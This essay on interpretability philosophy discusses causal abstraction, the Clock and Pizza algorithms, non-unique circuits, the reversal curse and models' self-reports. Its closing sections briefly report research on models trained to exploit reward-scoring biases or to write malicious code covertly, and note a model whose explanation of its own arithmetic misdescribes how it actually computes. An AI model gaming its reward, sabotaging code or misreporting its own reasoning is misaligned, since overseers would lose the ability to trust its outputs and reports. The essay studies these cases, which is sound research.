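The overlap rule with 261 listed exceptions resembles the rules in a famous puzzle from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers all fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

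If someone now asks her for 68 + 57, she should answer 125 if she has been following addition and 5 if she has been following quus. Her past answers can't show which it was. According to Kripke's sceptic, her instructions to herself don't help either, because she may have understood words like "count" in some equally odd way.

Part of the puzzle is easy to answer for a trained network. Researchers can run a network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has far too many inputs to test them all, but its weights still determine its output for each one. Researchers can also look inside a network for whatever computing quus would require, such as a component that responds to whether a number is at least 57.

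This doesn't settle what the network should answer. If it outputs 5 for 68 + 57, it may be computing quus correctly or adding badly. Kripke made the same point about machines. They can break down, and he thought that what counts as a breakdown depends on the designer's intentions. This is the earlier problem of where a network's standard of correctness comes from.

How the network gets its answers is a separate question, and looking inside doesn't automatically settle it, because the same indeterminacy can arise for a part of the network. Suppose researchers find a group of 200 units whose combined activity matches the sum of two numbers in every case they try. If the numbers are all small, the activity also matches quus in every case. The researchers have replaced a question about the network's behaviour with one about the behaviour of a part. This is still worthwhile, because a part is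 easier to understand than the whole.

### Changing a strategy and a network together

Causal abstraction is an influential standard for judging whether an algorithm matches what happens inside a network. An algorithm meets this standard if changing one of its variables always gives the same output as changing the matching part of the network.

At least two algorithms can add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A left-first algorithm computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$. A right-first algorithm computes $T = y + z$ and then $x + T$. Both algorithms always give the same output. A network for this task could have two hidden units, one equal to $x + y$ and the other equal to $z$, and an output unit that adds them.

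To test the left-first algorithm, we match $S$ to the unit for $x + y$ and choose two inputs, a base (2, 3, 4) and a source (5, 1, 0). On the source, $S$ is 6. If we run the algorithm on the base but replace its $S$ with 6, the output is 6 + 4 = 10. Making the same replacement in the network also gives 10. In the right-first algorithm, $T$ is 1 on the source, so replacing $T$ on the base should give 2 + 1 = 3. But in the network, copying the first hidden unit from the source gives 10, copying the second gives 5, and copying both gives 6.

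In symbols, let $A$ be the algorithm, $V$ one of its variables, $N$ the network and $H$ the part of the network that we match to $V$. The condition is that for every base $b$ and source $s$,

$$N\big(b;\,H \leftarrow H(s)\big) = A\big(b;\,V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

where the arrow means that we replace a value with the one it has on the source. If the algorithm has several inner variables, the outputs must also agree when we replace any combination of them.

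Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers use a score called interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of $n$ tests in which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[N\big(b_i;\,H \leftarrow H(s_i)\big) = A\big(b_i;\,V \leftarrow V(s_i)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. With random digits from 0 to 9, the left-first algorithm scores 100%, and the right-first algorithm scores at most 10% on average, whether we match $T$ to one hidden unit or to both. For this network, then, we can use internal evidence to single out one of the two algorithms, which we couldn't do from its behaviour.

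### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a similar success with trained networks. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms, both of which start by placing each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm, their name for the procedure Nanda and colleagues had described, adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which usually lies inside the circle, and gets the answer from the line on which that midpoint lies.

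An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a clock with 59 hours, but some are close to it.

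The two algorithms therefore give a possible answer $c$ different scores. The Clock's score is the cosine given earlier, $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, and the Pizza's has an extra factor:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with standard attention to one whose attention they fixed at a constant value, and both added correctly.

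| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention | What the Pizza predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the numbers, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | A low value |
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in either number's representation | 99% | 33% | A high value |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% | Errors for numbers that are nearly opposite |

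When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for numbers a certain distance apart. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's scores with one circle, and the Clock formula for 75%. Both procedures fit the same answers, like Quine's two grammars, but the researchers still had evidence about which one each network used. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers used circles at all, so many of the others may have used less familiar methods.

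Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and studied all the units with the same frequency together. In the Clock network too, the inputs to these units formed a disc, as they would if the network added the two points rather than their angles. They trained hundreds more networks and found the two kinds of network nearly indistinguishable in this respect. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice. If they are right, the earlier account of Nanda and colleagues' network is wrong about how it combines the angles, but the evidence that it depends on five frequencies would stand.

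The dispute isn't over. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses Zhong and colleagues' distance measure to classify networks, and its networks score between 0.976 and 0.990, far from what a Pizza network would score. It also reports that the Clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial data that follow the Pizza formula exactly, and that the Pizza formula does equally well on artificial Clock data. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence until researchers have tried its rivals.

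One step in the original analysis also has the form of Kripke's puzzle. After finding the midpoint, a Pizza network has to double the midpoint's angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues checked that the MLP layer does this by running it on all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. This establishes what the layer computes but not how, just as the network's right answers didn't establish how it adds.

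### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A system could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and return true if either check succeeds.

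The researchers tried two ways of finding an explanation. First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

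These numbers depend on several assumptions. The explanations used only logical operations on true-or-false variables. The task had just four combinations of inputs, with some noise added, so an explanation didn't have to get much right. The researchers also counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

That last choice makes the total sound worse than it is. If a network contains two copies of an algorithm, both explanations can be true, and only the claim that either copy is *the* mechanism is false. Other differences may not matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable with no effect on the output can turn one faithful circuit into another. It is more worrying that two different algorithms both passed the swapping test perfectly.

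The number of explanations grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four tasks, perhaps because each unit then had to compute more. But none of the networks had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one minimal mapping.

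Recent work suggests that the problem extends to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of non-uniqueness in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons and found that alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It also found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different but defensible choices of method were not interchangeable, so we can't assume that they are always the same mechanism described differently.

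But networks with the same behaviour can also differ in ways that careful experiments reveal. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that all kept perfect track of whether they had received an odd or even number of ones. Because the networks were small, the experimenters could test every set of hidden units in each one to find the smallest set that carried this information well enough to control the answer. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

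### When the mapping does the work

In the three-number example, one hidden unit matched $S$. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use a mapping that translates a layer's activations into new quantities. They replace one of these quantities with its value from another input, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. They usually train the mapping until the replacements produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

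Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so that different inputs always produce different activations.
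- At every layer, some pattern of activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem does not apply to the two-unit network for adding three numbers, because that network loses information. Its hidden activations are the same for (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4), although $y + z$ is 7 for the first and 8 for the second, so no mapping can recover $y + z$ from them. Sutter and colleagues think that large networks usually keep enough information to satisfy the theorem's assumption approximately, and they show that transformers almost certainly satisfy it before training, if we ignore rounding.

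If a layer keeps everything, each activation pattern works as a label for one input, which roughly explains why the theorem holds. A complicated enough mapping can take the label, work out the algorithm's variables for that input, and, after a replacement, find a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The mapping works much like the look-up machine. It contains the algorithm, and the network needs to supply only the labels and a way of producing each output.

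Sutter and colleagues went further in their experiments than the theorem required. They gave models sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested had a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a complicated mapping, it matched untrained language models with random weights almost perfectly. It also matched small models that never learned the task. But a mapping didn't always succeed. In a different task, one algorithm's match stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of their mapping.

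This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as enough evidence of a strategy, because a network with random weights doesn't rely on the order of names for anything. The causal-structure view therefore needs some limit on the mapping and a reason for that limit.

### Restricting the mapping

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which compute each new quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. In the language experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but said they couldn't turn it into a formal argument. They also noted that the mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear mappings may learn some of the task.

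The way a network computes gives us a reason to restrict the mappings to simple ones. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use a quantity that is such a sum. If only a ten-layer mapping can extract a quantity, the network may never extract it. We can therefore judge a mapping's simplicity by how much computation the rest of the network would need to use the result. This standard doesn't give a precise cut-off, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent things in non-linear ways.

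But a linear mapping doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A network could add three numbers by copying each to its own hidden unit and then adding all three at once. For the left-first algorithm, we can map $S$ to the first two units together and change it by changing both units equally. To replace the base's 5 with the source's 6, we add a half to each, which gives 2.5, 3.5 and 4 and an output of 10. For the right-first algorithm, we replace $T = 7$ with 1 by subtracting 3 from each of the last two units, which gives 2, 0 and 1 and an output of 3. Both outputs match the algorithms' predictions, and the same is true for any other inputs.

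We can't choose between the two algorithms by simplicity, because each is the other with $x$ and $z$ exchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally minimal explanations. Any preference that respects the symmetry ranks them equally.

In other cases a strategy's simplicity can be evidence, provided it is simple for the network. People find the Clock more natural than the Pizza because they already know how to read a clock. But the Clock requires the network to multiply, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with the simple function in an MLP unit. Zhong and colleagues found that reducing the role of attention, which can multiply, made networks tend towards the Pizza, and increasing it made them tend towards the Clock. Assuming that the networks used the method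 people find simpler would therefore have been wrong for many of them.

This partly answers Quine's worry about choosing a system of rules for its simplicity. If training favours solutions that need less weight or suit the network's units better, then we have reason to expect strategies that are simple in that sense. A short English description is a much weaker reason to expect a strategy, since it counts only to the extent that strategies with short descriptions are also easy for a network to learn.

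### Predicting new interventions

We could also require a mapping to predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. This test works well against mappings that behave like look-up tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. Its earlier success had depended on the names in its training examples, so that success was poor evidence that the model tracked the order of names in general.

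A strategy that is supposed to serve many inputs should pass such a test, but the test has to be difficult enough. Sutter and colleagues' complicated mappings generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, so a researcher who tested only sentences of that kind would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

New interventions also cannot separate explanations that predict the same result for every intervention. Suppose we set the first unit of the copying network to 10 while it processes (2, 3, 4). This corresponds to changing $S$ from 5 to 13 in the left-first algorithm, and to changing $x$ from 2 to 10 in the right-first algorithm. Both predict an output of 17. The two algorithms will agree however we change the units, because the output depends only on the total of the three.

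The network uses neither of these algorithms. It adds all three numbers in one step, so the question of which pair it adds first has no answer. That question did have an answer for the two-unit network, which combined $x$ and $y$ before $z$ had any effect on the result.

### Several true descriptions

Some apparently rival explanations are compatible because one is more abstract. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks both follow a version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, since 7 × 13 = 91. For example, several of these numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10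 does both.

In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer less exactly, by giving high scores to the right answer and a few near misses. McCracken and colleagues think this template describes the networks whether they add angles or average points, just as programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures. If so, a researcher can study why a network needs several frequencies without settling the dispute about the Clock, but may need to settle it before changing a particular unit.

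This reply works when the descriptions are at different levels, but it can't reconcile all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. They held the level and aim of explanation fixed, and the explanations still differed on which logical operation a given unit performed. Two conflicting readings might both be harmless summaries, but they can both be right about what the unit does only if "right" means no more than fitting the tests. Accepting every reading in that weaker sense amounts to the convenience view.

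Méloux and colleagues suggest that more of the alternatives might be ruled out if an explanation had to account for all of a network's states and give a causal justification for anything it left out. They also draw a comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Physicists use both without expecting an experiment to favor one. A realist about strategies could accept a few ties of this kind, but if nearly every strategy were tied with thousands of others, it would be much harder to claim that one of them was the network's own.

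### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many disputes arise because researchers draw stronger causal conclusions than their experiments allow. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three kinds of causal question and applies them to a language model that refuses some requests.

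| Kind of question | Example | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Whether the model uses those activations when it refuses |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For a particular prompt that the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | Whether the same change would work for other prompts |

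They also recommend that researchers say which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. We couldn't find the difference by looking at them or weighing them, but we could find it with a magnet. Similarly, what we can learn about a network depends on what we can do to it, and the evidence usually fits more than one explanation.

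Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them to see how often researchers overstate their results. About half of the claims could be read more strongly than the methods supported. The result of this pilot study depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. The study therefore shows that the usual wording is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

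Joshi and colleagues may be too pessimistic when they say researchers mostly can't verify answers to counterfactual questions. We can't go back and see what a person would have said if one thing had been different, but we can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it the same. That seems to answer many counterfactual questions. As they point out, though, we still have to decide what to hold fixed, and it is hard to know whether changing an activation changes one concept, such as harmfulness, or several at once.

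They also reply to the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help with practical tasks, so it need not be unique. They argue that an explanation's success on one task is a reason to expect success on another only if that success rules out explanations that would work for the first task and fail for the second. This is convincing for cases like the mapping that failed with new names, where a pragmatist would also want to know about the failure in advance. It has less force when the remaining explanations predict the same results for anything anyone could do to the network, as with the two ways of adding three numbers. A pragmatist then loses nothing by leaving the choice open, which a realist has no reason to oppose.

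*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that identifying a network's one true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. That is right for a claim about one exact procedure, but many claims about strategies are less specific. Suppose a researcher copies the state that records missing words from one sentence pair into another. The network then gives the answers that the overlap rule predicts, including for words and sentence types that she didn't use to find the state. She may not know whether the network looks up each word or compares two counts. But if every explanation consistent with her results makes the answer depend on shared words, she can say that the network relies on word overlap.

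A researcher can't conclude from the swapping test that a network assumes that sentences with shared words agree. The test compares only the network's internal values and outputs, so it can't determine what the internal state is about.

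## Whether a strategy is available outside the task that formed it

A network that only sorts sentence pairs can't use the overlap rule for anything else, such as interpreting a contract. Even if one of its states has false content, the network uses that state for only one task, and many philosophers would say that it therefore isn't a belief.

### States that feed into beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the term "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One example is whatever stores the grammar of a speaker's language. After hearing a few examples, a speaker can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, but she can't say how she does it.

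His other examples come from experiments on vision. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a pattern of random dots, one to each eye, with a section shifted sideways in one copy. People saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they couldn't report it. E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive, but they generally couldn't point to any difference between the pictures.

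Stich thinks we hesitate to call these states beliefs for two reasons. People can usually report what they believe, and beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that they combine freely with one another. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Her own language system may have stored that rule since childhood, but this doesn't lead her to conclude anything about Chomsky.

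The ability to report a state may not always come with the ability to reason with it. A later post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who consciously judges that the rule holds but doesn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky. We should therefore ask separately whether a network can describe its strategy and whether it can use that strategy for anything else.

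In 1981, Evans drew a similar contrast between tacit knowledge and belief, using the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he may also warn his children about it or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants. For Evans, a belief has to be able to serve many projects. A speaker's tacit knowledge of her grammar is more like the rat's state, because it serves only her speaking and understanding of the language.

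By this standard, the overlap network doesn't believe the overlap rule. But it may have a real cognitive relation to the rule that is narrower than belief, so the rule need not exist only in the researcher's description. Stich's reply to the philosopher Gilbert Harman supports this. Harman held that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that we use beliefs in inference, he saw this as a reason to say that we believe the stimulations. Stich agreed that inference probably reaches that far back, but concluded that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If so, a speaker can have a psychologically real relation to a rule of grammar without believing it, and a network might have much the same relation to the overlap rule.

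This reply seems right, but Stich's account of content weakens its support for the content view. He thinks a state has a content to the extent that its causes, its effects or the inferences it supports resemble those of a belief with that content. There is no minimum resemblance, and whether we should assign the content depends on our purposes. The state's causes and effects are facts about the network, but whether to call the state an assumption about sentences is partly up to us. The more tasks a state serves, the more it resembles a belief, and the less our purposes can justify denying that it has the content.

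### From "A is B" to "B is A"

We can test how widely something is available to a model by teaching it in one form and asking for it in another. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in which the name came first and 30 in which the description came first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and then asked about the facts in both orders.

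| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A person who can't think of a name will often recognise it when someone else says it. The model showed no sign of similar recognition. For the facts that gave the name first, Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the right name after the description, and they couldn't distinguish it from the probability assigned to a random name.

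Another of their experiments is more relevant to strategies because it used instructions. They trained Llama models on 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions, along with worked examples for 1,000 of them, and tested the models on the other 100. The models got more than 80% right when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7% right when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms describe the same behaviour, but the models could follow the instruction only when the question came before the answer, as it does in the task.

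Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and because its developers may have trained it to avoid some questions about individuals.

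GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so it had what Shea would call a content-general ability to reverse statements. But it couldn't always apply this ability to information stored in its weights. Training seems to have left only a one-way step there from one content to another. A strategy in the weights might be limited in the same way. For example, a step from "dog" to "barks" doesn't by itself take a network from "never barks" to "not a dog".

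Later work shows that these 2023 results don't hold for every way of training a network. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. However, this training may give a model two separate steps, one in each direction. That would make the model more useful without giving it a single state that serves both tasks.

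Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether a network can learn reversal as a general rule. They used six relations and their inverses, as "wife" is the inverse of "husband". They trained the network on facts in both directions for some people and in only one direction for others, then tested it on the missing direction. When each person was represented by a single unique symbol, small transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

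Standard transformers fail at this when they have to read and produce ordinary names. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. A model may represent a person one way when it reads about her and another way when it predicts her name, so it never connects the two facts. Learning about one person may also disturb what the model has stored about people with similar names. A network that predicted representations instead of words did much better, but the researchers had to build in knowledge of where those representations were.

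If this diagnosis is correct, whether a network can use a fact in a second task depends largely on whether it represents the same things the same way in both tasks. This probably varies between networks, and between facts in one network, so the failures of 2023 don't show that anything stored in the weights can be used for only one task.

### Asking a model how it does something

A language model can also answer questions about itself, so we can check whether it meets Stich's other condition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that fails it. As we saw, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating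 people's explanations, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such hints.

This strategy resembles a subdoxastic state in that the model uses it but can't report it. Even so, a strategy the model can't report can serve many subjects. A feature that helps with sums like 36 + 59, for example, also helps the model predict the year of a journal article.

Even if the model had described its real method, that wouldn't have shown that it had access to the method. If most people added that way, the model would have learned the explanation from their writing, and the explanation would have been correct by luck. A correct self-description is evidence of access only if the model would have described itself differently had it used another method.

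A model's account of how it reached an answer sometimes matches its computation. Anthropic reports that when Claude found the square root of 0.64 by first finding the square root of 64, features for that intermediate step were active inside it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. They warn that their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

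A model provides better evidence of access when it describes a policy that nobody has described to it. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on examples in which it picks the riskier of two bets, without using words like "risk" or asking it about itself. If the model then calls itself bold, it can't have copied this from the examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) studied how little fine-tuning is enough to produce self-descriptions of this kind. It was enough to add a single rank-one change to the model while keeping its original weights fixed. This change has the same form as the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations reproduced the full effect. The representations involved were specific to each kind of behaviour, which suggests that the model didn't have one general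 ability to describe its policies.

This makes it unlikely that the model learned its self-description separately, as it seems to have learned its explanation of addition. But the self-description may not be the result of access either. A vector related to risk could make the model more likely both to choose risky bets and to use words like "bold". In the same way, a cheerful mood can make someone leave large tips and accurately call herself generous, even if she has never thought about her tips.

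If a common cause explains the self-descriptions, they should get worse when the cause is absent. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that they get worse when training ties a behaviour to a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. This may be because the vector is inactive when researchers ask about the behaviour without the trigger. By contrast, a person who is reckless only when drunk can know this about herself while sober.

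Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict a measure of their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever someone puts to them. The models became much better at predicting their behaviour from before the fine-tuning, which was the training target. But the fine-tuning had changed how they behaved, so a model could still be wrong about its current behaviour.

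In another test, the models' reports about themselves improved after training. But training had also made each model's behaviour more typical, so predictions based only on the average behaviour of several other models improved too. The reports can be evidence that a model knows something about itself in particular only if they improve more than these predictions do.

### States that a model can report and reason with

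Self-descriptions would be better evidence if the states a model reports also guided its reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found states that Anthropic's Claude models can report and also use in reasoning. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work unconsciously. According to the theory, we can report something and reason with it once it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

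To find such states, they looked for directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

This measures how a small change to the activations at one position affects the last layer at the same position or a later one, averaged over many positions and 1,000 texts. Combining this average with the model's rule for choosing words gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. The J-space is the set of patterns that combine a small number of these directions. Typically about 25 of the directions are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

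These directions are linked to speech by definition, but, more surprisingly, the models also reason with them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Over 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, such replacements worked 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

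A model can also use one direction for many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, the replacement gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The failures were mostly in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. But the successes are what we would expect of a state that meets Stich's and Evans's conditions, since the model can report it and use it for several purposes.

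Other information affects what the model does without entering the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of similar length, it starts new lines in about the right places, so it must keep track of how long each line is. But Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-space while it did this. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

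This is very similar to Hess's experiment. If he had asked the men about the pupils, some of them might have noticed the difference. Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state, rather than revealed one they already had. Likewise, a question about line length may lead the model to form a second state that it can report, while the state that controls its line breaks stays outside the J-space.

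The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected judgments of whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. So the models seem to make these judgments without the J-space, much as Stich's speaker makes them without access to her grammar.

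These results come from Anthropic's researchers studying the company's own models. Their method is also new, and they describe it as approximate and incomplete. It mainly detects concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments, so a state could be missing from the J-space as they measure it and still be available to the model for many purposes.

### Whether a strategy in the weights can enter the workspace

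"Spider", "France" and "46" are contents that a model uses on its way to an answer. A strategy in the weights is a way of getting from one content to another, so it may affect the workspace without appearing in it. Suppose a language model relies on word overlap. The fact that no word is missing could enter the J-space, and the model could then report it or use it to look for plagiarism. But the step from there to "the hypothesis follows" could remain in the weights. To have the assumption itself in its workspace, the model would need to be able to use it as a premise, for example to conclude that changing the order of the words in a sentence can't change who paid whom.

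In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did find words for a strategy in the J-space. They told a model that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked whether it would repeat that choice. "Repeat" or "switch" became active, depending on which emotion the prompt named, and swapping them reversed the decision. But the prompt had already mentioned both options, so this shows only that a strategy can enter the J-space from the prompt.

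Models that researchers had trained to misbehave provide more relevant evidence. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-space of a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-space of a model that tended to write malicious code. Something the models learned in training therefore seemed to affect the J-space. But a few words are not enough to state a policy. The word "bias" would fit a model that was trying to avoid bias just as well, so we would need to know how the model used the word.

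Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing concepts such as "honest" from the J-space undid most of the improvement. So a self-description learned in training can affect a model's behaviour, unlike Claude's explanation of addition, which seems to have had no effect on how it added. But this model learned the description before its behaviour changed, so we can't infer that a model can describe a strategy it first learned without words.

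Researchers could test whether a model has access to a strategy like this by taking a model that relies on word overlap and describes itself as doing so, then changing the mechanism behind its judgments. If the description stayed the same, the model would probably have learned it separately. If the description changed too, it would depend on the mechanism or share a cause with it. Evidence of access would be stronger if the model could also use the description for other purposes, such as warning a user that its answers about passive sentences could be wrong, or checking who paid whom before advising the judge about his taxes.
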